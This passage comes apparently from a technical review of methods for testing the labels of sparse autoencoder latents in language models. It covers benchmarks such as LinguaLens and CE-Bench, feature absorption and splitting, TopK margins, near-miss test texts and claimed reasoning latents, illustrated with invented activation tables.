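LinguaLens also tests three latents on related constructions. The past-tense latent was active on 80 of 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". A latent for adversativity, the relation that "but" expresses, was active on 76 of 80 target sentences and on none of the sentences with sequential, causal, parallel or conditional links. A latent for intransitive verbs was active on 74 of 80 target sentences and on none of the sentences for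 its four controls. These results rule out labels such as "any suffix" or "any connective", which the original pairs could not do. But the test covers only three of 145 phenomena, and the paper does not describe how they were chosen.

GPT-4o, a language model, judged whether each high-scoring latent matched the phenomenon it scored highly for. Three linguists reviewed 290 of these judgments and agreed with 279. In the counts that Jing and colleagues report, GPT-4o accepted ten latents that the linguists rejected, and rejected only one that they accepted. GPT-4o was therefore more lenient than the linguists, although Jing and colleagues say the opposite.

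The authors also steered with a few of the latents and had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent than in unsteered output. As a control, they steered with random latents from the same layer. A second score, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), combines the effects of raising the latent and switching it off, each measured against the control. Politeness scored highest, with an FIC of 46.9. Raising its latent made the text more polite in 60% of trials, against 32% for random latents. The past-tense latent, which had a perfect FRC, got an FIC of only 8.3, since raising it worked in 12% of trials, against 4% for random latents.

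This is the same gap Arad and colleagues measured between what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. FIC also gives half credit to an effect in the wrong direction, so the simile result still added to the simile score even though switching off the simile latent reduced similes in 48% of trials, compared with 52% for random latents.

### CE-Bench

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) also compare activations on contrasting texts, but they grade a whole SAE rather than the label of any one latent. They wanted an interpretability score that doesn't require a language model as judge, because judges can give different answers on different runs.

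The subjects came from 117 million entries in WikiData, a public database. These were filtered down to about 16,000 familiar things and ideas, from which 1,000 subjects were sampled and checked by hand. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of stories for each subject, 5,000 pairs in total. The model first described the subject "in its high, extreme form", then described the exact opposite without using the subject's name. It wrote a short story from the first description and rewrote it to fit the second.

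The example that Gulko and colleagues print differs in several attributes, although they call the result a tightly controlled contrast. For the subject "computer", one story describes the Apex Computer, which maps the weather and designs molecules, and the other describes the Null Device, which sits in a dusty corner and cannot add two numbers. The Apex story is longer and more triumphant and uses more technical vocabulary, while the Null Device story is full of "no" and "not". Because the instructions forbid the subject's name in the second description, the word "computer" disappears along with the concept. The Apex story also repeats the instruction's phrase "in its high, extreme form". A latent for negation, gloomy prose or the word "computer" could separate these stories as well as a latent for computing power.

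To score an SAE, Gulko and colleagues average each latent's activation over all tokens of a story, which gives a list of averages $V_1$ for one story and $V_2$ for the other. The contrastive score is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$ after rescaling. The independence score takes $V_1 + V_2$ and finds the latent that differs most from its own average over all 5,000 pairs. The final score is

$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

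where $C$ is the contrastive score, $I$ the independence score, and $S$ the SAE's sparsity measure.

Taking the largest entry in $|V_1 - V_2|$ means that a single latent determines each score, whatever it represents. This is a reasonable way to test whether an SAE has any latent that reacts strongly to the difference between two stories, but it doesn't test whether a person would label that latent correctly. To test a label, it is more useful to pick the latent first and then compare its entry in $|V_1 - V_2|$ between pairs in which the label implies a difference and pairs in which it doesn't.

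Gulko and colleagues checked CE-Bench by comparing its ranking of 48 SAEs with rankings from SAEBench, an existing benchmark that uses a language model for its interpretability score. The two benchmarks put a pair of SAEs in the same order 77.30% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.71. On CE-Bench, wider dictionaries scored higher than narrower ones, and the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B scored higher than early and late ones. They acknowledge that GPT's style may bias the stories and that short fiction covers a narrow range of text.

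The 77.30% probably overestimates how well the method would agree with SAEBench on new SAEs, because the sparsity term's weight, 0.25, was chosen out of several tried for giving the best agreement on those 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, agreement was 70.12%. The other 45 SAEs in the study had no SAEBench scores.

### Finding a latent and testing its label

LinguaLens has a similar problem, because its main scores come from the same pairs it used to select latents. New pairs can test a latent that already has a label, but LinguaLens starts with a phenomenon and searches for latents that separate its pairs. The search keeps latents whose average difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$ is in the top quarter, ranks them by FRC and sends the top ten to GPT-4o. A latent with a low FRC on those pairs would not have made the list, so the reported FRC values had to be high.

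With very few pairs, a latent can get a perfect score by chance. Some latents in SAELing have index numbers above 259,000, so a layer holds roughly 260,000 of them. If each fired on a random tenth of all sentences, the probability that one fires on a given sentence but not on its rewrite would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that it does so for five pairs in a row would be about six in a million. Among 260,000 latents, one or two would get a perfect score without representing the attribute being tested. With 50 pairs, this would practically never happen.

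More pairs don't help when the pairs resemble each other. If a language model expands five sentences into 50, many of them may share words, sentence structures and topics. A latent for something else that every $s^+$ happens to contain would separate all 50 pairs, and 500 more from the same source. The researcher would then label the latent with the phenomenon the pairs were meant to test, and the same pairs would appear to confirm that label.

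*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that the words in the pairs influence what a search finds. The team used pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". They looked for the latents that do most to make two small models choose "has" or "have", then tested the set on pairs they had held back. The latents in early layers were typically tied to specific tokens, which made them hard to evaluate because the held-back pairs contained different tokens. The team therefore left out the first third of the set and tested the rest. In this test, about 100 components accounted for most of the performance of the smaller model, Pythia-70M, and about 500 did for Gemma-2-2B.

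The third that they left out is the interesting part for someone labelling latents. An early-layer latent that separates "girl" from "girls" may represent plural nouns or just the word "girls". Only pairs with other nouns, such as "parents", "managers" and "secretaries", would distinguish the two.

Holding out a random share of the pairs is the usual safeguard against overfitting, but it may not be enough when the pairs come from templates. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looks for latents that respond to grammatical violations. It uses 80% of the *BLiMP* pairs to tune settings such as how many latents to keep, and tests on the other 20%, with every phenomenon in both parts. This protects against tuning to individual sentences. But the *BLiMP* sentences were generated from templates, so the held-out pairs probably share many words and sentence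 patterns with the rest, and a latent that responds to a template rather than to the violation would still do well on the test.

A stronger test set uses different nouns, verbs and topics from the search set, and if possible a different kind of edit. For "apologies", the search might use the pairs about upset mothers, and the test might use pairs about the dog and the wasp, a late parcel and a politician's statement. It helps if another person writes the test pairs, because one writer tends to reuse the same constructions. The tester should also settle the wording of the label before measuring any test pairs.

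Sometimes a test pair contradicts the label, and the tester revises the label to fit. This is often the right response, but the pair can't then count as evidence for the revised label, so the tester needs new pairs to test it.

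## Measuring the response and explaining a silent latent

Running a pair of texts through the model gives two lists of activations, with one value per token. The tester then has to summarize each list in a form that can be compared with the label, and decide what counts as firing and how many pairs are enough. The same activations can count as a pass or a failure depending on these choices. If the latent stays silent on a text that the label covers, the cause may be the label, the SAE or the prompt.

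### Recording where the latent fires

A latent labelled "apologies" might have an activation of 8 on "wrong" and 0 on every other word in the recipe sentence "The last edition gave the wrong amount of salt, and we are sorry". A tester who keeps only the maximum activation, 8, would record that the latent fired on an apology. But the apology comes after "wrong", so the model had not yet processed it, and the latent must have responded to something else, perhaps the mention of a mistake.

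A maximum can also hide a response. Suppose instead that the activation is 8 on "wrong" and 5 on "sorry". In the control sentence, which ends "and we changed it", the activation is 8 on "wrong" and 0 on every later token. The maximum is 8 in both sentences, so comparing maxima misses the latent's response to "sorry".

The tester can avoid both mistakes by saving the activation at every token and taking the maximum over the span from the first token that differs between the two texts to the end. Activations before that token are identical in both texts, so they can't show the edit's effect. The span should run to the end because a latent may fire a little late, for instance on the full stop after "sorry". The tester should also record which word has the maximum. If it is "sorry" in one pair and "salt" in the next, the label is probably missing something. Many models put a special marker before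 the first word, and testers should exclude it because its activation vector is often far larger than those of other tokens.

Averaging over all tokens, as Gulko and colleagues do for their stories, makes the result depend on text length. A latent that activates at 10 on one token and 0 elsewhere averages 1 over ten tokens and 0.1 over a hundred. This isn't a problem for short texts of equal length.

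### The paired difference and the threshold

For pair $i$, let $a(s_i^+)$ be the latent's highest activation in the window for the text with the concept, and $a(s_i^-)$ the same for the text without it. The paired difference is

$$d_i = a(s_i^+) - a(s_i^-), \qquad r_i = \frac{d_i}{M}$$

where $M$ is the latent's highest activation on a reference corpus, and $r_i$ gives the difference as a share of it. The division is needed because raw activations have no natural unit. An SAE could double a latent's activations and halve the length of its direction, and the reconstruction would be the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record how an SAE scales its decoder directions. Dividing by $M$ removes the problem but adds a smaller one, since a larger corpus usually contains a higher maximum and a single strange text can set it. The tester should report which corpus it was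 and how many tokens it had.

The usual threshold for firing is zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of which latents are active together, both use it. This threshold is simple and matches the decoder, since any positive activation adds something to the reconstruction. But labels tend to describe a latent's weak activations badly, and a zero threshold counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that a latent may be active on every example but strongly active only on those with the concept. Such a latent would score badly at a threshold of zero, even though its activation is very informative.

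A higher threshold, such as 10% of $M$, solves that, but it also counts weak responses as silent. It's best to fix the threshold before running the pairs and to report the counts at a threshold of zero as well.

The activations in the next table are invented, and $M$ is 20. The slash marks what differs between the apology and its control. The maxima are taken over the whole text to demonstrate the recipe's fault described above.

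| Pair (apology / control) | Apology | Control | $d$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I / You upset your mother last night, and I am sorry. | 12.0 on "sorry" | 1.0 on "sorry" | 11.0 | 0.55 |
| My dog bit / A wasp stung your son, and I am sorry. | 9.0 on "sorry" | 0 | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| We / They lost your parcel, and we are sorry. | 14.0 on "sorry" | 0 | 14.0 | 0.70 |
| The last edition gave the wrong amount of salt, and we are sorry / changed it. | 8.0 on "wrong" | 8.0 on "wrong" | 0 | 0 |
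| I / He misled this House, and I regret it deeply. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I scratched your car, so please forgive / phone me. | 1.5 on "forgive" | 0 | 1.5 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of zero, the latent fires on five of the six apologies and two of the controls. At a threshold of 2 (10% of $M$), it fires on four apologies and one control. If the tester also takes the maximum only over the window after the first difference, the latent fires on three apologies and no longer fires on the remaining control, the recipe. Reporting only one of these counts would be accurate but would leave out most of what the tester learned.

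The mean difference is 5.9, or 30% of $M$, but none of the six pairs is close to that. Three have a difference of 9 or more and three have 1.5 or less. With so few pairs, printing all of them is better than summarising.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the latent fires on every one of $n$ texts that the label covers. If its true failure rate on such texts were $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases would be $(1-p)^n$. Failure rates that make this probability smaller than 5% are hard to believe, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is the $p$ at which it equals 5%:

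$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no failures, the bound is about 26% for 10 cases, 9.5% for 30 and 3% for 100. One failure in 30 raises it to about 15%. The tester needs separate bounds for texts where the latent should fire and texts where it should not. For Templeton and colleagues' code error latent, the five successes bound the rate of unexpected silence at 45%, and the single negative case bounds the rate of unexpected firing at 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

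Even those figures are too generous, because the formula assumes that the cases are drawn at random from a population, and the bound applies to that population. The apologies that a tester happens to think of are not a random sample from a population such as the apologies in a corpus, and their failure rate depends on whether the tester prefers easy cases or awkward ones.

Hand-written prompts are not independent either, because one person's sentences tend to resemble each other. Texts written by a language model have a similar problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten texts at a time to test each latent. The same two or more tokens came right before the word under test in 27.9% of pairs of texts written for the same latent, compared with 18.0% of pairs of corpus texts that activate the same latent.

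To bound the latent's failure rate, a tester would draw passages from a corpus at random, ask people who can't see the activations to mark the ones with the concept, and then measure the latent on all of them. If one passage in a thousand contains an apology, finding 100 apologies means reading about 100,000 passages. Hand-written prompts take much less work. They can't establish the bound, but a single well-chosen prompt on which the latent's response doesn't match its label is enough to show that the label is false as written.

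### How often latents miss their concept

Tian and colleagues used generated texts to estimate how often latents are silent when they should fire. For each latent, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 corpus excerpts that activate it, but no label for the latent, and had the model write ten new texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. For SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

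Some latents do far worse than the averages. In one of the million-latent SAEs, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of how well a label predicts activations. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. A latent can therefore have a label that scores well and still miss most of the concept.

A latent might also stay silent because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad texts. To check, annotators rated 62 texts on which the latent had been silent, mixed with texts that do activate it and texts written for other latents. They called 79% of the silent texts "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that do activate it. The silent texts look right to people, but a latent could still depend on a detail that people don't notice. It would then respond reliably to something narrower than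 anyone has described.

The average sensitivity of all latents is probably lower than these figures, because the study left out latents with fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing when their own examples were shortened. These two filters removed 51% of the latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

If a latent stays silent on a fair test text, that counts against its label whatever the cause, because the label is a claim about when the latent fires. Knowing the cause helps the tester decide whether to reword the label, look at other latents or fix the prompt. But a tester can find a possible cause for any silence, so they should accept one only after running a check that could have ruled it out.

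### Faults in the prompt

Tokenization is the easiest thing to check. Most tokenizers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word at the start of a line. An unusual spelling can split a word into pieces, so "apologise" may not contain the token that makes a latent fire on "apologize". The tester should print the tokens of the text that failed to activate the latent and of a corpus text that activates it, then repeat the test with the word in the same form as in the corpus.

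A prompt may also be unlike the text the SAE was trained on. Hand-written prompts are usually a sentence or two, while SAEs train on passages of a hundred tokens or more, and a latent can go silent when it has too little context. When Tian and colleagues shortened their examples to ten tokens on each side of the active one, many latents went silent and had to be removed.

To check whether a prompt is too short, the tester can take a corpus text on which the latent fires and cut it to the prompt's length. If the latent stops firing, the prompt is too short to test it, and both texts of the pair need the same paragraph of ordinary text in front. Very long prompts and unfamiliar kinds of text can also cause problems. An SAE trained on 128-token passages can reconstruct later positions badly, and one trained on web pages can reconstruct chat transcripts badly. If the reconstruction error on a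 prompt is far above its usual level, the latent's silence on that prompt is weak evidence about the label.

### A score just below the cut-off

The encoder's score before the cut-off, $z = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$, is the pre-activation. In a plain ReLU encoder the cut-off is zero. A JumpReLU encoder, which is the type in the Gemma Scope SAEs that Tian and colleagues studied, learns a separate cut-off $\theta_i$ for each latent:

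$$f_i = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\theta_i$ is 4, and $z$ is 3.9 on "I misled this House, and I regret it deeply" and −6 on the version with "He". Both activations are 0, so the paired difference is 0, but the pre-activations differ by 9.9. The latent nearly fired on the apology but was far from firing on the control. If $z$ were −6 on both, the encoder would not be distinguishing the two sentences. Only the pre-activations distinguish these two cases, and saving them takes no extra computation.

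A score just below the cut-off suggests that the label describes the encoder's direction well but overstates how much of the concept activates the latent. This still counts as an unexpected silence. The encoder may also have computed the wrong score. It works in a single pass, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a slower method, which searches for the best combination of latents for each input, can do better. But a better reconstruction would not by itself show that its latents match the intended concepts.

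### A TopK encoder with no room left

At each token, a TopK encoder ranks all latents by score, keeps the $k$ highest, and sets the rest to zero. There is no fixed cut-off, so whether a latent fires depends on the scores of the other latents. Suppose $k$ is 3, the two highest scores are 9.0 and 7.5, a latent for apologies scores 3.10, and a latent for weather scores 3.05. If changing one word raises the weather latent's score to 3.20, the apology latent is set to zero, although its own score has not changed.

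The latent's distance from the cut-off is its active margin,

$$m_i = z_i - z_{(k)}^{\text{others}}$$

where the second term is the $k$-th highest score among all the other latents. In the example the margin was 0.05 before the edit and −0.10 after it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, asked GPT-4o to paraphrase texts, and counted how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They varied $k$ and the number of latents separately, with three training runs for each combination. The table gives results for rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors), averaged over three dictionary sizes.

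| $k$ | Share of rare latents that stay active | Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Keeping more latents makes each one less reliable because scores further down the ranking lie closer together. With a large $k$, the last few latents kept are almost tied with the ones left out, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Quadrupling the size of the dictionary made almost no difference (0.575 to 0.570).

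A latent's margin predicts whether it will drop out after a paraphrase. Huang and colleagues sorted active latents by margin into eight equal groups, and 94.1% of the group nearest the cut-off went silent, against 0.6% of the farthest group. In one of their examples, a sentence about the pop group BIGBANG transcending language, rewording moved a latent from the last of 128 places to 155th. They warn that such examples show only a change of rank, because some of the latents in the last places have negative scores and the ReLU had already set them to zero.

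These numbers may not apply to a tester who reads activations token by token. Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over each text and fed the average to an SAE that was trained to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. The rates also vary by model. In their largest SAEs, rare latents stayed active 93% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65% in Gemma-2-9B.

To check whether a latent is silent because other latents crowded it out of the top $k$, the tester prints its rank and score on the silent text. A positive score with a rank just outside the top $k$ means it was crowded out. Printing the margin by which the latent makes the top $k$ on texts where it fires is also useful, since a latent with a thin margin may go silent after an edit that has nothing to do with the label. JumpReLU encoders don't have this problem, and neither do BatchTopK encoders, which apply the limit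 on active latents across many tokens during training but use a fixed threshold afterwards.

### Absorption by a more specific latent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a different way for a latent to miss a case. It follows a latent in an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the latent's firings that are on S words, and recall, the share of S words on which it fires. By a formula from Makelov and colleagues, an F1 of 0.81 guarantees only that both are at least 0.68, so the latent could be missing almost a third of S words.

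The main "starts with S" latent misses some words, including "short", which the model can spell. A second latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, fires there instead. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found that removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing it no longer mattered much, so the "short" latent had absorbed the main latent's role on this word.

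The sparsity penalty explains why training produces a "starts with S" latent that is silent on "short". Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles, each has length 1, and the activation vector for "short" is their sum. Two latents can reconstruct this vector with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent whose direction points along the sum can reconstruct it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. When that latent is active, the "starts with S" latent has to stay silent, or the reconstruction would contain too much of the "starts with S" direction.

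Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When the second concept could occur only together with the first, the first concept's latent fired on that concept except when the second was present.

They also measured how common absorption is in real SAEs. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, directly on the activation vectors to recognise first letters, and looked at tokens that the probe classifies correctly while the main first-letter latents are silent. For each of these tokens, they found the latent whose removal does the most harm. The token counts as a case of absorption if that latent's direction overlaps with the probe's (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and removing it does clearly more harm than removing the runner-up. The absorption rate is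 the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. This measure is cautious because it misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

Tian and colleagues' results agree with this: wider SAEs had less sensitive latents, and SAEs with more latents active per token had more sensitive ones. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as more latents were active per token, though only for rare latents in TopK SAEs, under paraphrase, and with averaged vectors. Both could be true if allowing few active latents encourages absorption while allowing many puts more latents near the cut-off, but no one has separated the two effects in the same SAEs.

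Absorbed cases look arbitrary, so a tester can miss them. Someone who tried "snake", "sand" and "sister" would have confirmed the label and had no reason to try "short". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar pattern for meaning, in which a latent for numerical quantities stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own latents. Testers should therefore list common special cases of the label and test each at least once.

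When a general latent is silent, a tester can list the latents that fire on the same token and look for a narrower one, such as "short" or "dates". If the narrow latent's direction overlaps with the general latent's, and the same word silences the general latent in several different sentences, absorption is the likely cause. Removing the narrow latent and watching the output, as Chanin and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence. Whether or not absorption is the cause, the model may well have the information. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

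### A concept spread over several latents

Sometimes no single latent covers the whole concept. In an SAE on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". A tester who labelled the first one "starts with L" would find it silent on every capitalised test word. This is easy to handle once the tester knows about the split, because each latent has a clear label of its own.

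Makelov and colleagues found a worse kind of splitting. Their test sentences have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". One attribute of these sentences, which of the two names comes first, has only two values. The SAEs they trained on these sentences often spread this attribute over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences, and the groups hardly overlapped. No meaning seemed to connect the sentences in a group, so latents like these have no good label.

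A tester can check for splitting by scoring a group of latents together. Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and treat a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 as a sign of splitting. With a few dozen pairs, a simpler test is whether every apology activates at least one latent in a small group while no control activates any. The tester has to choose the group using other texts first, because among hundreds of thousands of latents, a few will always happen to fire on the apologies that the original latent misses.

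Groups of latents often match a concept better than single latents do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from SAEs trained on image models to attributes of birds in photographs, and combinations consistently beat the best single latent. But using every active latent is too broad. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that when a text is edited in controlled ways, the change in the set of active latents does not match how much people think the meaning has changed.

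### A stronger concept that hides a weaker one

Makelov and colleagues also describe occlusion, in which two concepts share an activation vector and the SAE learns latents mostly for the stronger one. They studied an attention head, a component that looks up earlier words, in GPT-2 small at the end of sentences like the one about Mary and John. Both names influence what the head looks up, and removing either has about the same effect on the model's answer. But the part of the vector that represents Mary, the name the model should produce, is slightly larger than the part for John.

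That slight difference had a large effect on what the SAEs learned. Across many training settings, the best SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the names in Mary's role, but for at most 10% of the names in John's role. To test whether the difference in size was the reason, Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the stronger signal from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents the SAEs learned for names in John's role.

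Occlusion takes place during training, so rewriting the prompt can't undo it. The tester finds that even the best candidate latent for the weaker concept misses most cases. The right check is a linear probe trained on the activation vectors. If the probe recognises the concept in new texts and no latent does, the model represents the concept and the SAE left it out. A concept can also lack a good latent simply because it is very rare in the training data. In the bird study, the latent that best matched "purple underparts" retrieved four photographs, and none showed a purple bird, apparently because too few birds in the training data had that colour.

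### A label that is too broad

If all these checks come out negative, the most likely explanation is that the latent represents something narrower than its label. The first sign may be that the latent fires much less often than the concept occurs. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the instructions for GPT-4.1-mini, the texts it wrote activated the latents less often than texts based on the examples alone. From the samples they read, they thought the labels were sometimes too general.

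The tester compares the texts that fire the latent with those that don't and looks for a difference. In the invented table, the latent fired on the apologies about the mother, the son and the parcel, which all contain "sorry" and concern the listener's own relative or property. The politician's statement has neither feature. The recipe contains "sorry" but mentions no relative or property of the reader's, and the apology for the scratched car concerns the listener's property but doesn't contain "sorry". The description "apologies that use 'sorry' for harm to the listener's family or property" would fit all six pairs at the threshold of 2, if the tester takes the maximum from the window.

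The tester wrote this label to fit the table, so only new pairs can test it, such as "I spilled your coffee, and I am sorry" and "I spilled some coffee, and I am sorry". If the latent fires equally on both, the narrower label is wrong too.

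## Texts that carry the usual words without the concept

A latent can also fire on a text that its label excludes. Most excluded texts are poor tests for this. If a latent labelled "apologies" does not fire on a weather forecast, that result fits almost any label. A near miss is a better test because it has the usual words or form of the concept but lacks the concept. The misspelled "rihgt" in an English request for directions was a near miss for the code error latent.

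### Writing near misses

The tester first needs to find the usual words. Running the model and the SAE over a corpus gives the latent's activation at every token, and tokens can then be ranked by their average activation. The same calculation works for phrases of two or three tokens. A single strange occurrence can put a rare token at the top, so each entry needs a minimum number of occurrences. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, required five for a token, three for a pair and two for a triple.

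Suppose the list for the apology latent begins with "sorry", "apologise" and "we are sorry". The tester then writes texts that contain these words but no apology, defined earlier as the speaker accepting responsibility and expressing regret.

| Near miss | What it keeps | Why it isn't an apology |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen was in a sorry state. | The word "sorry" | The word has another sense |
| She told the children to say sorry. | The word in its usual sense | The speaker only reports a request |
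| We are sorry to hear about your accident. | The whole phrase | The speaker did not cause the accident |

If the latent fires on the kitchen sentence, the word alone is enough to activate it, and the label is false as written. If it fires only on the accident sentence, it may represent either the phrase or regret in general, and the tester needs another near miss to distinguish them. If it fires on none of the three sentences, that is evidence against the word, the phrase and general regret as labels, but not against a narrower label such as "apologies from companies".

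Comparing the near misses with a real apology of similar length makes the results easier to interpret. If the latent doesn't activate on the real apology either, its failure to activate on the near misses means little. The size of the activation also matters. A latent that reaches 14 on real apologies and 2 on the kitchen sentence responds slightly to the word, but the word doesn't explain most of its activation on real apologies.

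A program can also insert the top tokens into existing texts. This quickly produces thousands of test cases, but most are broken English, such as "sorry apologise sorry The council will resurface the road in March". If the latent fires on that text, the words are enough even without grammar. A failure to fire is harder to interpret, because the latent may need a normal sentence around the word. Inserted words can also introduce the concept. Adding "we are sorry" to a letter about a late parcel turns the letter into an apology, so it is no longer a near miss.

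### The claim that some latents encode reasoning

The largest published use of near misses concerns reasoning. Models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer tend to use words such as "wait", "but" and "let". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that fire selectively on such words. Amplifying these latents raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened the written reasoning by 20.5%. They also report evidence that the latents exist only in models with reasoning abilities, and interpret them as reasoning features.

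Other studies choose latents that are more active on written reasoning than on other text. With both methods, a chosen latent may represent vocabulary or style instead of reasoning, because written reasoning also differs from other text in those ways. Either method would select a latent for the word "wait".

Ma and colleagues set three conditions that a genuine reasoning latent has to meet:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
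- It does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in written reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They use selection by contrast to test the first condition, inserted tokens to test the second, and paraphrases to test the third. The definition is deliberately strict, so a latent that responds partly to reasoning and partly to the word "therefore" does not qualify.

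### Why an SAE might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting word latents. They model the activation vector during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

$\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in written reasoning, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and division into steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to the cue and to each other.

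The dictionary in the model is ideal and contains exactly these $k$ directions. The activations $z_1, \dots, z_k$ minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their sizes. The solution moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue therefore keeps an activation of $a - \lambda/2$, if $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. For the other directions together, Ma and colleagues prove that

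$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, which falls very quickly as $u$ grows.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1, so that the cue and the varying part are equally strong, and let $\lambda$ be 0.5. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75. If the varying part spreads over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.25, and the SAE keeps at most 1.4% of the varying part's squared length. With 16 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.25 and the bound rises to 48%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK encoders.

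This effect depends only on how many directions the varying part occupies, unlike absorption, where a specific latent takes over from a general one. But the argument assumes much of what it needs to show, because it puts the cue in one fixed direction and assumes that reasoning has no such direction. If models had a direction that is active whenever they reason, the same formula would preserve it as easily as the direction for the word "wait". The theorem therefore applies only if reasoning has no stable direction, and only experiments can tell whether it has one. Ma and colleagues call the theory's value motivational and say that it does not model how SAEs are trained.

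### How the candidates were chosen

For written reasoning, Ma and colleagues used two collections. One contains worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and the other about 6,000 questions on general subjects with step-by-step answers. Their other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English writing. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation:

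$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}^{\,\text{other}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became the candidates.

The researchers repeated this for 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of the two reasoning collections with each of seven model layers. Six of these layers come from two Gemma 3 models, and one comes from a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Six more configurations use Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the last two rank the latents by other measures. In the main configurations, the average $d$ of the 100 candidates ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

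These effects are medium to large by convention, but the candidate latents are still weak detectors. In one configuration, a candidate latent activated more strongly on a random piece of written reasoning than on a random other text only 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The typical candidate therefore barely met the first condition, even before the other tests.

The 64-token limit probably affected which latents became candidates. According to the appendix, texts were truncated, so only the start of each was kept. Written reasoning often starts with a plan, such as "First, I need to", and reaches its inferences later. Many of the published candidates respond to such openings. A latent that is active when a contradiction is identified 300 tokens into a proof would have had little chance of selection.

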